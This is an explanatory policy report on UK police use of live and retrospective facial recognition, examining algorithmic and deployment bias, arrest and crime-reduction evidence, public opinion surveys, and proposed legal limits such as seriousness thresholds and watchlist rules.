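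### Is the new algorithm "without bias"?

In its November 2026 announcement, the Home Office said that the new algorithm for retrospective searches was "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". It did not name the algorithm, but it almost certainly meant Idemia's, which it had chosen for a new national matching service and which the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) had already tested.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results makes a narrower claim, that at some settings the algorithm is highly accurate with "no significant demographic variation in performance". Police can therefore choose a threshold at which the test did not detect a difference between groups. They could also choose a different one, and the Home Office said that the police could later change the national settings as "a matter of operational policy". NEC's and Corsight's systems also passed at some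 settings.

In December 2025, the department told reporters that the new algorithm had "no statistically significant" bias, according to the AI Incident Database. Eleven months later the claim had become "without bias", which no test on a few hundred people could prove. The new algorithm may well be much fairer than Cognitec's old one, and replacing the old one is an improvement. But whether searches are fair will depend on the threshold the police choose and whether they keep to it when detectives ask for more leads.

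### Where the cameras go and whom they look for

Even software with the same error rate for every ethnic group could burden some groups more than others if police used it more in some neighbourhoods. This is deployment bias, and changing the algorithm would not remove it. Suppose the software wrongly flagged one passer-by in 100,000. If police scanned 400,000 faces a year in one neighbourhood and 100,000 in another, they could expect four false alerts a year in the first and one in the second.

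Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, found that over half of London's live deployments were in areas where the proportion of Black residents was above the city's average (London Assembly, 2026). This suggests an unequal burden, but the figure would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of all London's areas, or of its crime hotspots, are also above that average. The people scanned in a shopping district also don't necessarily live there.

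The makeup of the watchlist also affects who is wrongly flagged, because the software tends to confuse people of the same ethnicity and sex. A list with many young Black men on it puts other young Black men at greater risk of a false alert. It also leads police to correctly stop more of the young Black men who are on it. Whether that is fair depends on how those men came to be listed, including earlier decisions about whom to arrest and charge.

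The mix of people police search for also matters in retrospective searches. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the highest-ranked wrong candidate at a threshold of 0.7. When the searched pictures came equally from six groups defined by ethnicity and sex, 37 per cent of those candidates were Black women. When the pictures matched the ethnicity and sex of people the police arrest, the figure fell to 9 per cent. The laboratory concluded that fairness can depend more on whose pictures police search for than on algorithmic bias.

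The algorithm still affected who was wrongly picked out in that calculation. Black women made up about 1 per cent of the arrests but 9 per cent of the wrong candidates, while White men made up 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the wrong candidates. The test database exaggerates the contrast because it held equal numbers from each group and the real database does not.

Dadge argues in *Facial recognition policing* that algorithmic accuracy is only one of many issues in police use of the technology. A force whose software passed every test could still send its camera vans mostly to Black neighbourhoods.

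### What the promised tests would have to measure

The government has promised independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. To be useful, the tests would have to report false alerts and missed matches separately for each group, at the threshold and watchlist size each force uses. The pass mark would need to apply to the group with the worst results, because an average can hide a failure like the one for Black women in the Corsight test.

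The tests would also need many more people, because a few faces cause most of the errors. In the searches with NEC's software, one volunteer's photographs strongly resembled five different strangers, and Mansfield could not work out why. Sending the same 400 people past the cameras again would not show how common such faces are.

The laboratory has now tested NEC's, Cognitec's and Corsight's software on the same volunteers, which makes the results easier to compare but leaves the same gaps in all of them. All five deployments took place on bright summer days, so the tests provide little evidence about how the software performs in rain or on winter evenings. The laboratory did not analyse people of mixed ethnicity separately, because it chose to gather more volunteers and pictures from the Asian, Black and White groups. It also did not test the human check on which the Home Office relies heavily.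 An officer who finds it harder to tell strangers of another ethnicity apart might correct false alerts less often for some groups than for others.

Mansfield suggested that police might be able to check a particular watchlist for unequal error rates before using it. That would catch problems that a single national test of the software could miss, because watchlists change between deployments.

Forces would also have to keep measuring errors once the cameras are in use, which privacy protections make harder. To work out whether Black passers-by face a higher risk of a false alert, a force needs to know how many Black people walked past, but the system deletes their faces immediately and does not record their ethnicity. Keeping that information for everyone would make the scanning more intrusive. Observers could instead estimate the ethnic make-up of the crowd from short samples, as the laboratory's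 staff did to estimate its size, counting people in one minute of every half-hour of video.

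## Do the cameras catch offenders and reduce crime?

The cameras lead police to people they are looking for. By April 2026 the Metropolitan Police had made more than 2,100 arrests using them. The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is much weaker. It consists mainly of one before-and-after comparison in Croydon, which cannot separate the effect of the cameras from everything else that changed.

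### Whom the Met arrested

In the year to September 2025, the Met's 203 deployments produced 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests, or almost five arrests per deployment. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, counts 549 arrests of people wanted by the courts, 347 of people wanted by the Met, and 85 for breaches of conditions, such as those on registered sex offenders. These add up to 981, 19 more than the total, so some people presumably belonged to more than one group.

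Over a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspects in rape and domestic abuse cases, according to the Metropolitan Police. Zoë Garbett of the London Assembly, citing the same annual report, wrote in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that the most common offences were forms of theft, including burglary, followed by breaches of court orders and bail. The annual report listed no arrests for terrorism.

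Both descriptions can be true, but they are hard to reconcile with how the Met describes the results. In January 2026 Lindsey Chiswick, who leads its facial recognition work, said the cameras had taken more than 1,700 "dangerous offenders" off the streets since the start of 2024. That figure included roughly everyone the Met had arrested using the cameras, including thieves and people who had missed a court date.

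The cameras had also not been finding missing people, a use ministers expect the new law to allow. Officers told Garbett in 2026 that the Met's watchlists included no missing people, and the force had never used its power to deploy at a missing person hotspot.

More than half of the 2,077 alerts did not end in an arrest. For the calendar year 2025, Garbett counted 1,130 arrests and 925 stops after which police took no further action. Big Brother Watch (2025) disputed that police were using the cameras to find "serious wanted criminals". Very few of these stops were cases of mistaken identity, though. Police put some people on watchlists to check that they are obeying court orders, and many of them are. In Lewisham, the cameras identified a registered sex offender, but officers had to discover for themselves that he was hiding his internet history with an app that a court had banned him from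 using. He went to prison for 20 months.

Police had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of the first 1,400 or so people arrested. In Croydon they had charged or cautioned 193 out of 249, or 77.5 per cent. Some of the remaining cases may still have been open, and a person recalled to prison already has a conviction, so the Croydon figures don't support the conclusion in Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) that the cameras had not identified a criminal in almost a quarter of cases. A charge isn't a conviction, though, and the totals the Met has announced cover only charges and cautions.

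It is harder to tell how many of these people the police would have caught anyway. The Met's best examples are people it had failed to find for years. One man arrested at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival had been wanted by the courts for nearly a decade for harassing a woman. Another example was a 36-year-old woman who had missed a court date over an assault in 2004. Garbett pointed out that she was probably about 15 at the time, so someone who has been wanted for years isn't necessarily dangerous. The Croydon cameras also found a man wanted for a rape in the town only months earlier. His arrest matters far more, but detectives were presumably already looking hard for him.

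### Notting Hill Carnival

In the government's own example, from the 2026 Carnival, police stopped 86 registered sex offenders but arrested only seven, or 8 per cent. The year before, they stopped 30 and found three in breach of their conditions.

The Metropolitan Police's deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), provides stronger evidence. Over the two days, cameras at four locations scanned about 293,000 faces and raised 221 alerts. Officers made 129 arrests, more than double the 61 in 2025. The seven sex offenders were a small part of the total, and the other 79 probably account for most of the alerts that did not lead to an arrest.

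The Met said that in 2025 the cameras caught people wanted for serious and violent offences before they could join the Carnival and potentially cause harm. Some of them might well have hurt someone, but the number of arrests can't show how many would have. It also can't show whether stopping a sex offender who is obeying the rules makes anyone safer. The stop may remind him that the police are watching, or it may only delay him.

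### Deployments that found little

On 21 November 2026, police in Norwich scanned more than 7,000 passers-by without a match, according to a Norwich Evening News report summarised in Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026). But the inspector in charge said the cameras had generated "a great deal of positive engagement" with the public and that the patrols working alongside them helped to deter crime, according to Greatest Hits Radio's *Live Facial Recognition technology deployed in Norwich police operation*. By that standard, an operation can succeed without finding anyone, so these benefits are very hard to test.

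The result was not surprising, however. In March, Norfolk Police had scanned more than 50,000 faces in the city in three and a half hours and got two matches (Rimmer, 2026, *50,000 faces scanned in facial recognition technology trial in Norwich*). At that rate, scanning 7,000 faces would produce an average of 0.3 matches, and about three in four deployments of that size would find nobody. The March figure is therefore a better guide to the cameras' value in Norwich than the November one.

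Other places also get far fewer arrests than the Met from the same amount of scanning. The table below compares the Met's results with figures for Essex from Statewatch, for Ipswich from *Facial recognition van leads to two arrests in Ipswich*, and for the London borough of Westminster from Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
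|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2026 | 293,000 | 129 | 2,300 |
| Croydon static cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| All Met deployments, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | 3,100 |
| Westminster, 2025 | over 1 million | 147 | 6,800 |
| Ipswich, February 2025 | over 47,000 | 5 | 9,400 |
| Ipswich, 2026 | 27,531 | 2 | 13,800 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 |

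The length of the watchlist probably explains much of the difference. The Met's lists in 2026 mostly held between 17,000 and 19,000 people, while Cambridgeshire Police's lists in Peterborough held fewer than 600. The crowd matters too, since Westminster is full of tourists, who are unlikely to be on a London watchlist.

A low number of faces scanned per arrest means that police scan fewer innocent people for each person they catch, but it doesn't mean that the arrests are more important. A force could lower this number by adding thousands of minor offenders to its watchlist.

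Even the Met's results vary widely between deployments. Its cameras raised no alerts in Leytonstone on 5 August 2026 or in Shoreditch on 21 August, and about a dozen other deployments between January and early September ended without an arrest. In Brixton on 17 July, though, officers made 16 arrests in six hours. At the port of Holyhead in November 2025, a camera scanned 2,038 people over three days without an alert, according to the official record, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*.

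### Did the cameras reduce crime in Croydon?

The Met's main evidence on crime comes from its six-month trial of static cameras. The force reported that crime in the area fell 10.5 per cent compared with the same months a year earlier, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell 21 per cent. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, Chiswick presented the fall as a sign of the technology's power and said that "the public can see the difference".

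The cameras could have had this effect in two ways. Officers made 173 arrests, and 61 per cent of the offences behind them took place in Croydon, so the trial may have removed some people who would have offended there again. The cameras may also have deterred others, but they ran for only about 100 hours, little more than 2 per cent of the six months, so any deterrence would have had to last while they were switched off. That is possible, since passers-by can't easily tell whether a camera on a lamp post is running.

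But crime could also have fallen for other reasons, and the Met's comparison does not rule them out.

Crime may have been falling across London. According to the Metropolitan Police's *CPM Annual Governance Statement*, violence with injury fell by 18.3 per cent in 2024/25, a year that ended six months before the trial began. This figure covers only one type of crime, but it shows a large fall without static cameras.

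The usual solution is to subtract the change in a similar area without the cameras from the change in Croydon. If crime in comparable town centres had fallen by 8 per cent over the same months, the cameras could account for at most 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's 10.5 per cent fall. If it had risen by 2 per cent, their effect could be as large as 12.5 points. The Met's announcement gave no comparison area, so neither possibility can be ruled out.

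The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, so crime there might have fallen even without the cameras. Places with unusually high crime one year tend to have less the next, because part of the peak was due to chance.

The Met also used facial recognition in Croydon during the earlier period. Of the 249 arrests it made there with the technology between the start of 2024 and January 2026, 103 came from the static cameras and 146 from earlier deployments. The 10.5 per cent figure is therefore partly a comparison between two ways of using the cameras.

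Specialist officers and neighbourhood teams also worked at every camera operation, talking to the public and responding to alerts. Shoplifters may have stayed away because they saw the officers, in which case patrols without cameras might have worked just as well.

Some offenders may have moved to nearby streets. Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* took the 61 per cent figure as a sign that the cameras had targeted local crime rather than "simply displacing offenders". But the figure only covers where people had offended before police arrested them, so it can't show whether others moved elsewhere afterwards. To check for displacement, the Met would have to count crime in the surrounding streets.

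The fall in offences against women and girls is the most striking result, but it may also be the least certain. The Met announced the percentage but not the number of offences. If there were 100 offences in the first winter and 79 in the second, a change that large would happen by chance more than one time in ten. If there were several hundred, chance would be a poor explanation. Much of this violence also happens at home, where a camera on a shopping street could help only by leading police to the men responsible.

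In January 2026 the Met reported a 12 per cent fall in crime after 13 deployments in Croydon. Government Technology's *100 arrests after LFR pilot in Croydon* says the figure was for Fairfield, the council ward in the town centre. The Met promised to evaluate the trial's effectiveness and said it had no plans for permanent cameras elsewhere, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. By June it was planning to put static cameras in the West End, "building on the success of a pioneering pilot", according to the force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. No full evaluation appeared to be public at the start of December.

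The Met has also credited facial recognition with helping to reduce murders, and London's deputy mayor for policing, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, called it "a key part" of the force's work on homicide and violence. London had 97 homicides in 2025, its lowest rate per person on record. Arresting violent suspects may have helped, but a citywide total can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of everything else the police did that year.

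### What an arrest costs

Nobody outside the Met can work out what it spends on each arrest. In 2023 the force estimated that its software and hardware had cost £500,000. When Garbett asked for the full cost, the mayor replied that the cameras support wider operations, so "specific costs are not collated". The Met doesn't record the officer hours either, and nobody had submitted a business case for the technology. The force also refused a freedom of information request for the number of officers at each deployment, arguing that the answer would harm policing.

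The Met nevertheless says that facial recognition "boosts productivity" and spares officers more expensive ways of finding people. That may be right. According to its log, the cameras ran for 106 hours in January 2026 and led to 112 arrests, so each arrest took a little under an hour for every officer at the scene. If 20 officers attended, that is about 19 hours of police time per arrest, excluding paperwork. Whether this is a good use of officers depends on how long they would need to find the same people by knocking on doors, and on what else they did during the deployment.

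In January the Met said static cameras had cut the average time to find a wanted person by more than half compared with vans. The log for that month roughly supports this, with an arrest every 37 minutes at the static cameras in Croydon and every 67 minutes elsewhere. But the Croydon cameras also scanned more faces, about 4,100 an hour against 2,600 at the other sites. Croydon had one arrest for about every 2,500 faces scanned, compared with one for every 2,900 elsewhere. Most of the advantage therefore came from the busier street, and a van parked there might have done almost as well.

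### What independent researchers have found

Karen Yeung of Birmingham Law School and Wenlong Li of Zhejiang University compared police trials of facial recognition in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice. They concluded that none had produced clear evidence that the technology made police better at finding suspects, according to Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*. The Met also claimed, without evidence, that its trials deterred crime and reassured the public. Cardiff University researchers who evaluated the South Wales police trials could not quantify any effect on crime prevention.

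The Met accepted that its testing between 2016 and 2020 was limited, but said its deployments had become more successful since. It made 804 arrests in 2024 and 1,130 in 2025, which supports that claim. The researchers' doubts about whether the cameras find wanted people now look dated, but their doubts about deterrence still seem relevant.

No controlled study of the cameras' effect on crime in Britain appears to have been published. The Home Office helped commission the Cambridge and National Physical Laboratory tests of the software in Essex, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026), but neither test was designed to measure crime.

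The new law may not produce evidence of whether the cameras reduce crime. In its *Options assessment* (2025), the Home Office proposed to judge the law by how the public, the police and others react to it, and by police data on how forces use the technology. Its plan for measuring success does not mention crime rates. It would consider a review only after the rules had been in place for at least three years.

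A proper test would not be especially difficult. The police could take 40 similar hotspots, choose half at random for the cameras, and send the same number of officers to each. They would then compare crime in the two groups and in the streets around them. The Met already has much of the data it would need, because it has tracked crime in every hexagon of its London grid since September 2024.

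## Does the public support police use of facial recognition?

Most people in England and Wales support police use of facial recognition, but few do so strongly, and many would accept it only in some circumstances. In the Home Office survey *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), 64 per cent of adults supported it and 11 per cent opposed it. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said in November 2026 that people "by and large" support the technology but want assurances, TechRadar reported. She had written much the same eleven months earlier in her foreword to the Home Office consultation document, before anyone had replied, so her view probably rests more on the survey than on the consultation.

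### The Home Office survey

Researchers ran the survey online in January 2025. They invited 9,676 people, chosen at random from a standing panel, and 3,920 gave usable answers. They invited extra people from ethnic minorities and South Wales to get enough answers from each, then weighted the results to match the population. The weighted sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,700 people. The 64 per cent figure is accurate to within about two points if people who didn't respond hold similar views to those who did.

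The main question was how far people "support or oppose the use of facial recognition technology in policing". Only 14 per cent strongly supported it, while 49 per cent tended to support it and about a quarter took neither side. Just 25 per cent had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use, and 11 per cent had never heard of it, so opinions could change as more towns get the cameras.

That question also combined live scanning with searches after a crime, so the researchers described each use separately and asked how acceptable it was. The rest of the respondents were unsure.

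| Use | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective search for a suspect | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% |
| Live cameras, to find vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Live cameras, to find suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% |
| Officer's phone app | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% |

When the Home Office published the survey, it highlighted that 97 per cent of respondents found retrospective searches "at least sometimes acceptable" and 88 per cent said the same of live cameras looking for suspects. The 88 per cent could include people who, like Liberty, want a ban on live facial recognition with exceptions for serious need. The 59 per cent who called live searches for suspects always or usually acceptable are a better measure of support for routine use.

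People who answered "never" did not always hold to it either. When the researchers asked the 306 people who had rejected live searches for suspects about particular offences, 54 per cent accepted the cameras for murder, and only 30 per cent still rejected them for every offence.

The phone app was the least popular use, even though the researchers told respondents that the officer had reasonable grounds to stop the person. Support for the app ranged from 73 per cent when the person might harm themselves or someone else to 57 per cent when the person refused to give their details, the situation that most worries Big Brother Watch.

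### Which crimes and which places

People were most willing to accept live facial recognition in cases of terrorism, murder and sexual violence. They were less willing to accept it for fraud and anti-social behaviour, though a majority still did.

Location made a bigger difference. Most people found police use of facial recognition acceptable at airports (81 per cent), at riots (79 per cent), at protests (64 per cent), in shopping centres and high streets (61 per cent), and at festivals and carnivals (55 per cent). Only 37 per cent found it acceptable in residential streets.

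Of those surveyed, 79 per cent thought live cameras were always or usually acceptable in areas with a lot of crime, and 36 per cent thought so for areas with little crime. The Met's policy does not follow this distinction closely. It defines crime hotspots in relative terms, so even a quiet suburb has some, and many people who support cameras in high-crime areas might not support them there.

### Worries, trust and staying away

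The researchers also showed people a list of possible concerns. The most common was misuse or hacking of the technology (68 per cent), followed by false identification (49 per cent) and a lack of control over what data the police collect (46 per cent). Only 20 per cent chose bias. That figure might be higher today, because people answered almost a year before the Home Office released the test results on racial bias in the police database. The Home Office released those results hours after it published the survey, according to The Record's *British officials seek to expand facial recognition tech use*.

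Given a similar list of benefits, 75 per cent of respondents agreed that facial recognition makes it easier to catch criminals, but only 23 per cent said it made them feel safer.

Support depended heavily on trust in the police. Of those who trusted them completely, 81 per cent supported facial recognition, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not trust them at all. White people and people aged 55 and over were more likely than others to support it. Black people, people under 35, men, graduates, and lesbian, gay and bisexual people were more likely to oppose it. The Home Office warned that other factors might explain these differences between groups, and trust in the police may well be one of them.

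The survey also roughly measures the deterrent effect that campaigners fear. Four per cent of people said they would completely avoid a public area if they knew police were using live cameras there, and another 17 per cent would consider avoiding it or spending less time there. Two-thirds said it would make no difference, and 8 per cent would be more willing to go. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would stay away or consider it. These answers may not reliably predict what people do, especially when few of them know where the cameras are. But if even a quarter of the 21 per cent who would avoid the area or consider changing their plans did so, about one person in twenty would be using public places differently.

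### Who answered the consultation

In November 2026 the Home Office said that the consultation showed "strong support" for police use of the technology, along with a need for stronger safeguards. The consultation drew 1,849 replies, fewer than half the number of people in the survey. The main weakness of this evidence is that the respondents chose themselves. A random sample of the same size would be large enough for a good national poll.

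People are more likely to fill in a long government form if they care strongly about the subject or if an organisation they trust asks them to. Liberty published a guide to help its supporters respond to the consultation, telling them that wanting no live facial recognition at all was "a legitimate view", but that the Home Office and the police were committed to using it. Neighbourhood Watch, whose volunteers try to prevent crime on their own streets, also publicised the consultation, and its members may well see the cameras differently from Liberty's supporters.

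This kind of selection can reverse a result. In the survey, supporters outnumbered opponents by almost six to one. If opponents had been ten times as likely as supporters to answer the consultation, they would have sent 63 per cent of the replies from the two groups. Any split for or against the cameras among the 1,849 replies would therefore depend more on who took part than on what the country thinks.

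Some people may also have decided that replying to the consultation was pointless. Ministers announced 40 more camera vans while it was still open, which led StopWatch to call it "managed public staging" of a policy the government had already chosen.

Consultations are better for collecting arguments than for measuring public opinion. A regulator or police force can point out a problem that no pollster would think to ask about, and one well-informed reply may be more useful than a hundred others. In its formal response, the Home Office concluded that the public supported a specific law. This is easy to believe because police leaders and Liberty both want one, though for opposite reasons.

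### The public dialogue and the London focus groups

The government's third source was *Police use of facial recognition technology: a public dialogue*, which the Home Office listed among the evidence behind its proposals and described as "targeted engagement with under-represented groups".

A public dialogue differs from a survey mainly in giving people time and information. Science & Technology in Policing's *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication* describes a separate dialogue on police use of AI in general, in which 58 members of the public attended workshops and questioned the issues in depth after hearing from experts. A group of that size is too small to measure how common a view is nationally, but it can show why people hold it and whether they change their minds once they understand how watchlists and false alerts work. That is useful for a subject most survey respondents knew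 little about, and for hearing from groups that make up a small part of any national sample.

The Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026) describes three focus groups held in London in June 2026, with 36 participants. They discussed live facial recognition along with drones, number plate cameras, CCTV and AI. Many were frustrated with everyday policing but wanted the police to succeed, and most supported greater use of technology, with conditions. London has more live facial recognition than anywhere else in the country, so participants were more likely than average to have walked past a camera that uses it.

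### What independent polls found

The most useful independent poll asked about live cameras and a real government plan, the 40 new vans. Ipsos surveyed 970 adults in February 2026, and 64 per cent supported the vans while 17 per cent opposed them, according to its *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* (2026). Support matched the Home Office's figure of a year earlier, but opposition was six points higher. Live scanning may attract more opposition than facial recognition in general, or the public argument over the winter may have turned some undecided people against it. The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

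The Home Office survey probably did not find majority support just because the Home Office sponsored it. POST reports that the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, the Alan Turing Institute and King's College London all found much the same in their own research. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* surveyed more than 2,000 adults in June 2025 about live cameras and searches of CCTV footage. Liberty, a partner in that research, is a campaign group that wants to ban most live use and had no reason to exaggerate support for it.

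The purpose of the search matters in other research too. In Revealing Reality's *ICO Biometrics Report*, commissioned by the data protection regulator, 78 per cent of people were comfortable with using facial recognition to find missing people and 77 per cent with using it to identify suspects after an incident.

The public sounds much more hostile in polls that ask about fears. In May 2026, *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reported an Opinium poll in which more than three in five people feared that live facial recognition would wrongly implicate them, and almost 60 per cent saw it as a step towards a surveillance state. In August, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reported that most Londoners had concerns, including about errors, racial bias and privacy.

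These results are compatible with majority support. If 64 per cent of people support the new vans and almost 60 per cent see a step towards a surveillance state, at least one person in five must hold both views, provided the two polls reached similar samples of the public. These people may think the cameras are worth having but not trust every future government with them. The fear of being wrongly implicated is much greater than the measured risk, since the Met counted ten false alerts in more than three million scans. But people may reasonably worry about a rare mistake if they doubt officers would believe them.

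Public support was already conditional in 2019. YouGov surveyed 4,109 adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019), and according to the Home Office, about 70 per cent supported police use of facial recognition in criminal investigations. The later figure of 64 per cent does not show a decline, because the later question did not specify criminal investigations.

### When the burden falls on a minority

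Broad support makes it hard to argue that the public wants an outright ban, and in a democracy it gives Parliament a good reason to consider permitting the cameras. Cressida Dick, who led the Met when the Ada Lovelace Institute did its survey, said the choice should be "a political decision informed by what the public want".

National support for police facial recognition is a poor measure of whether its use is fair to the people it harms most. If a group made up 5 per cent of adults and its support fell from 60 to 10 per cent after a series of wrongful stops, national support would fall by only 2.5 points, which a pollster could easily mistake for chance. Eight of the ten people the Met's cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Home Office survey included 207 Black respondents, so any percentage for them alone is uncertain by at least seven points either way.

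The strong support for cameras in high-crime areas has the same weakness, because most of the people who gave that answer presumably live elsewhere. Residents of a crime hotspot may want the cameras even more than other people do, because they are more likely to be victims of crime, or they may resent having their faces scanned on every trip to the shops. A survey of several hundred people in each of a few hotspots, before and after police start using the cameras, would help show what residents think.

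A deployment's legality does not depend on public opinion. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, supports new legislation but says that live facial recognition and similar technologies "conflict directly with fundamental human rights". If police scan a street without a good enough reason, they breach those rights for the people who walk down it, even if two-thirds of the country approves.

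## When should the police be allowed to use the cameras, and who should decide?

The government has promised that the police will use live facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people "could be present" in an area. Almost any busy town centre would meet that test, so how much the new law limits police use of the cameras will depend on what else Parliament puts in it, such as a rule that the offence must be sufficiently serious or that someone outside the police must approve each deployment.

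### A sliding scale or a list of exceptions

In its consultation, the Home Office proposed weighing the harm the police want to prevent or detect against the intrusion on everyone else. To judge the intrusion, it would consider how many people a search affects, who sees the results, and whether the pictures came from other sources, such as passport applications. An imminent threat to life might almost always justify the technology. Less serious harms would need a stronger justification and more senior approval, but the Home Office did not propose a minimum.

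The European Union starts from a ban. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
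- finding or identifying a suspect in a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The list of offences includes terrorism, murder, rape, grievous bodily injury, kidnapping, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not burglary or theft. Liberty sets out these rules in its reply to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), and says they generally strike the right balance. The Act does not by itself give any police force permission to use the cameras. O'Sullivan's *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* (2026) reports that the EU's rights agency found member states would also need their own legislation.

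The eleven groups that called in June for a ban with exceptions took the EU's three purposes and defined them more narrowly. Big Brother Watch's *Joint statement on facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the groups' 18 recommendations as the minimum the bill must meet. It warns that the safeguards "interlock", so adopting only a few would weaken them all. Statewatch, one of the signatories, had earlier warned the Home Office against copying the EU at all. Its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* called the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The joint statement's narrower definitions partly address that complaint.

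The legal reform group JUSTICE (2026), another signatory, proposed a similar design in February, under which the police could use the technology only where the law expressly permitted it. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026), who teaches law at Brunel University, instead preferred an Act containing the general rules and key safeguards, with secondary legislation filling in the detail. Gikay argues that this would keep the rules adaptable, but the campaigners object to that flexibility.

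### How serious must the offence be?

A high minimum for the seriousness of the offence would end most of the police's current use of the cameras. The Met's most common arrests are for theft, and more than half of the people it arrested in the year to September 2025 were wanted by the courts, often for offences that would not meet the EU's test.

The EU and the British groups both set a four-year threshold, but the EU applies it to the maximum sentence for the offence, while the groups apply it to the sentence the particular suspect could reasonably expect. In England and Wales the maximum for theft is seven years, but hardly any shoplifter gets four. A rule based only on maximum sentences would therefore let the police scan a high street for shoplifters. The EU avoids this only because theft is not on its list of offences.

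The groups' list is broader than the EU's. They start with "qualifying offences" under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which already help determine how long the police may keep someone's DNA and fingerprints. These include burglary as well as sexual, violent and terrorism offences. But the four-year threshold for the expected sentence then rules out many suspects. For example, causing grievous bodily harm without intent carries a maximum of five years, so few suspects could expect four.

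The table applies the different rules to seven people. It covers only who may be on a watchlist, not where the police may put the camera or who has to approve it.

| Person | The Met's policy | EU AI Act | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult suspected of murder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 17-year-old suspected of murder | Yes | Yes | Only to prevent an imminent threat |
| Suspected burglar who could expect two years | Yes, at least where burglary is a main local crime | No | No |
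| Suspected shoplifter | Where theft is a main local crime | No | No |
| Adult who missed court over a minor offence | Yes | No | No |
| Registered sex offender who is obeying the rules | Yes | No | No |
| Missing person at high risk | If likely to be in the area | Yes | Yes |

The case for a high minimum is that the cameras scan thousands of uninvolved people to find each suspect. Liberty adds that "necessity is not the same thing as utility", so the police cannot justify the scanning just by showing that it helps them catch suspects.

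But a high minimum would exclude crimes that do serious harm. Many domestic abuse suspects could expect a prison sentence of less than four years, so under the joint statement the police could look for them only if they posed an imminent threat. The End Violence Against Women Coalition still signed the statement. The public would also allow much wider use of the cameras than the campaigners would. In the Home Office survey, 76 per cent accepted live cameras for burglary, theft and robbery, and 56 per cent for anti-social behaviour. However, respondents could tick as many offences as they liked and did not have to say how many faces they would scan to catch one offender.

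The Home Office also asked whether the number of offences and the characteristics of the victim should affect when police can use the cameras. A man who has stolen from the same shop fifty times may have done more harm than someone who has committed one offence on the EU's list. A sliding scale can take that into account, but it leaves the decision to whoever applies it. JUSTICE would at least rule out using the cameras for some conduct, including behaviour that is an offence only because a council has banned it through a Public Space Protection Order.

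The groups would apply the same four-year test to retrospective searches, which is harder to defend. A suspect's likely sentence depends partly on previous convictions, and the police usually don't know who the suspect is when they run these searches. The test could also have ruled out many of the searches behind the 127 arrests that the Home Office credits to retrospective facial recognition after the summer 2024 riots, since many rioters were sentenced to two or three years. In February, Liberty itself had suggested a lower bar for these searches, requiring a qualifying offence but no minimum sentence. That would be easier to apply and would still exclude the most minor crimes.

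Neither the EU's list nor the joint statement covers immigration status, so neither would allow the administrative immigration enforcement that The Dispute Index described in October.

### Who may be on a watchlist?

The Met seems to load much the same list wherever it uses the cameras, as the court evidence suggested it did in earlier years. Liberty found that every Met deployment in 2025 used a list of between 14,919 and 16,883 people, with almost no difference between Woolwich in the south-east and Wembley in the north-west. Liberty wants each list to be "bespoke, targeted, limited and transparent".

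One rule in the joint statement would force the police to use much shorter lists, although the statement does not cap their length. Before adding a suspect or a missing person, officers would have to try less intrusive ways of finding them, such as house-to-house enquiries or a public appeal, and record what they had done. Even if the paperwork took only ten minutes per person, a list of 17,000 would take more than 2,800 hours to prepare, not counting the enquiries themselves.

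This would make the police show that they need the cameras for each person. It would also remove much of the cameras' appeal, which is that they can find people the police don't have time to search for. The police presumably couldn't justify spending a week knocking on doors to find the man arrested at Notting Hill Carnival after nearly a decade on the run, but adding him to a list took almost no effort.

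Children are a separate problem, because the police may have good reasons to look for some of them. The College of Policing already tells forces in its guidance to take particular care that it is necessary to put a child on a watchlist. But Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights told the home secretary in December 2025 that the number of children on watchlists might mean the police were not taking enough care. After the policing minister, Sarah Jones, replied, the committee's chair pursued the subject further in a March letter, *Facial recognition technology* (2026).

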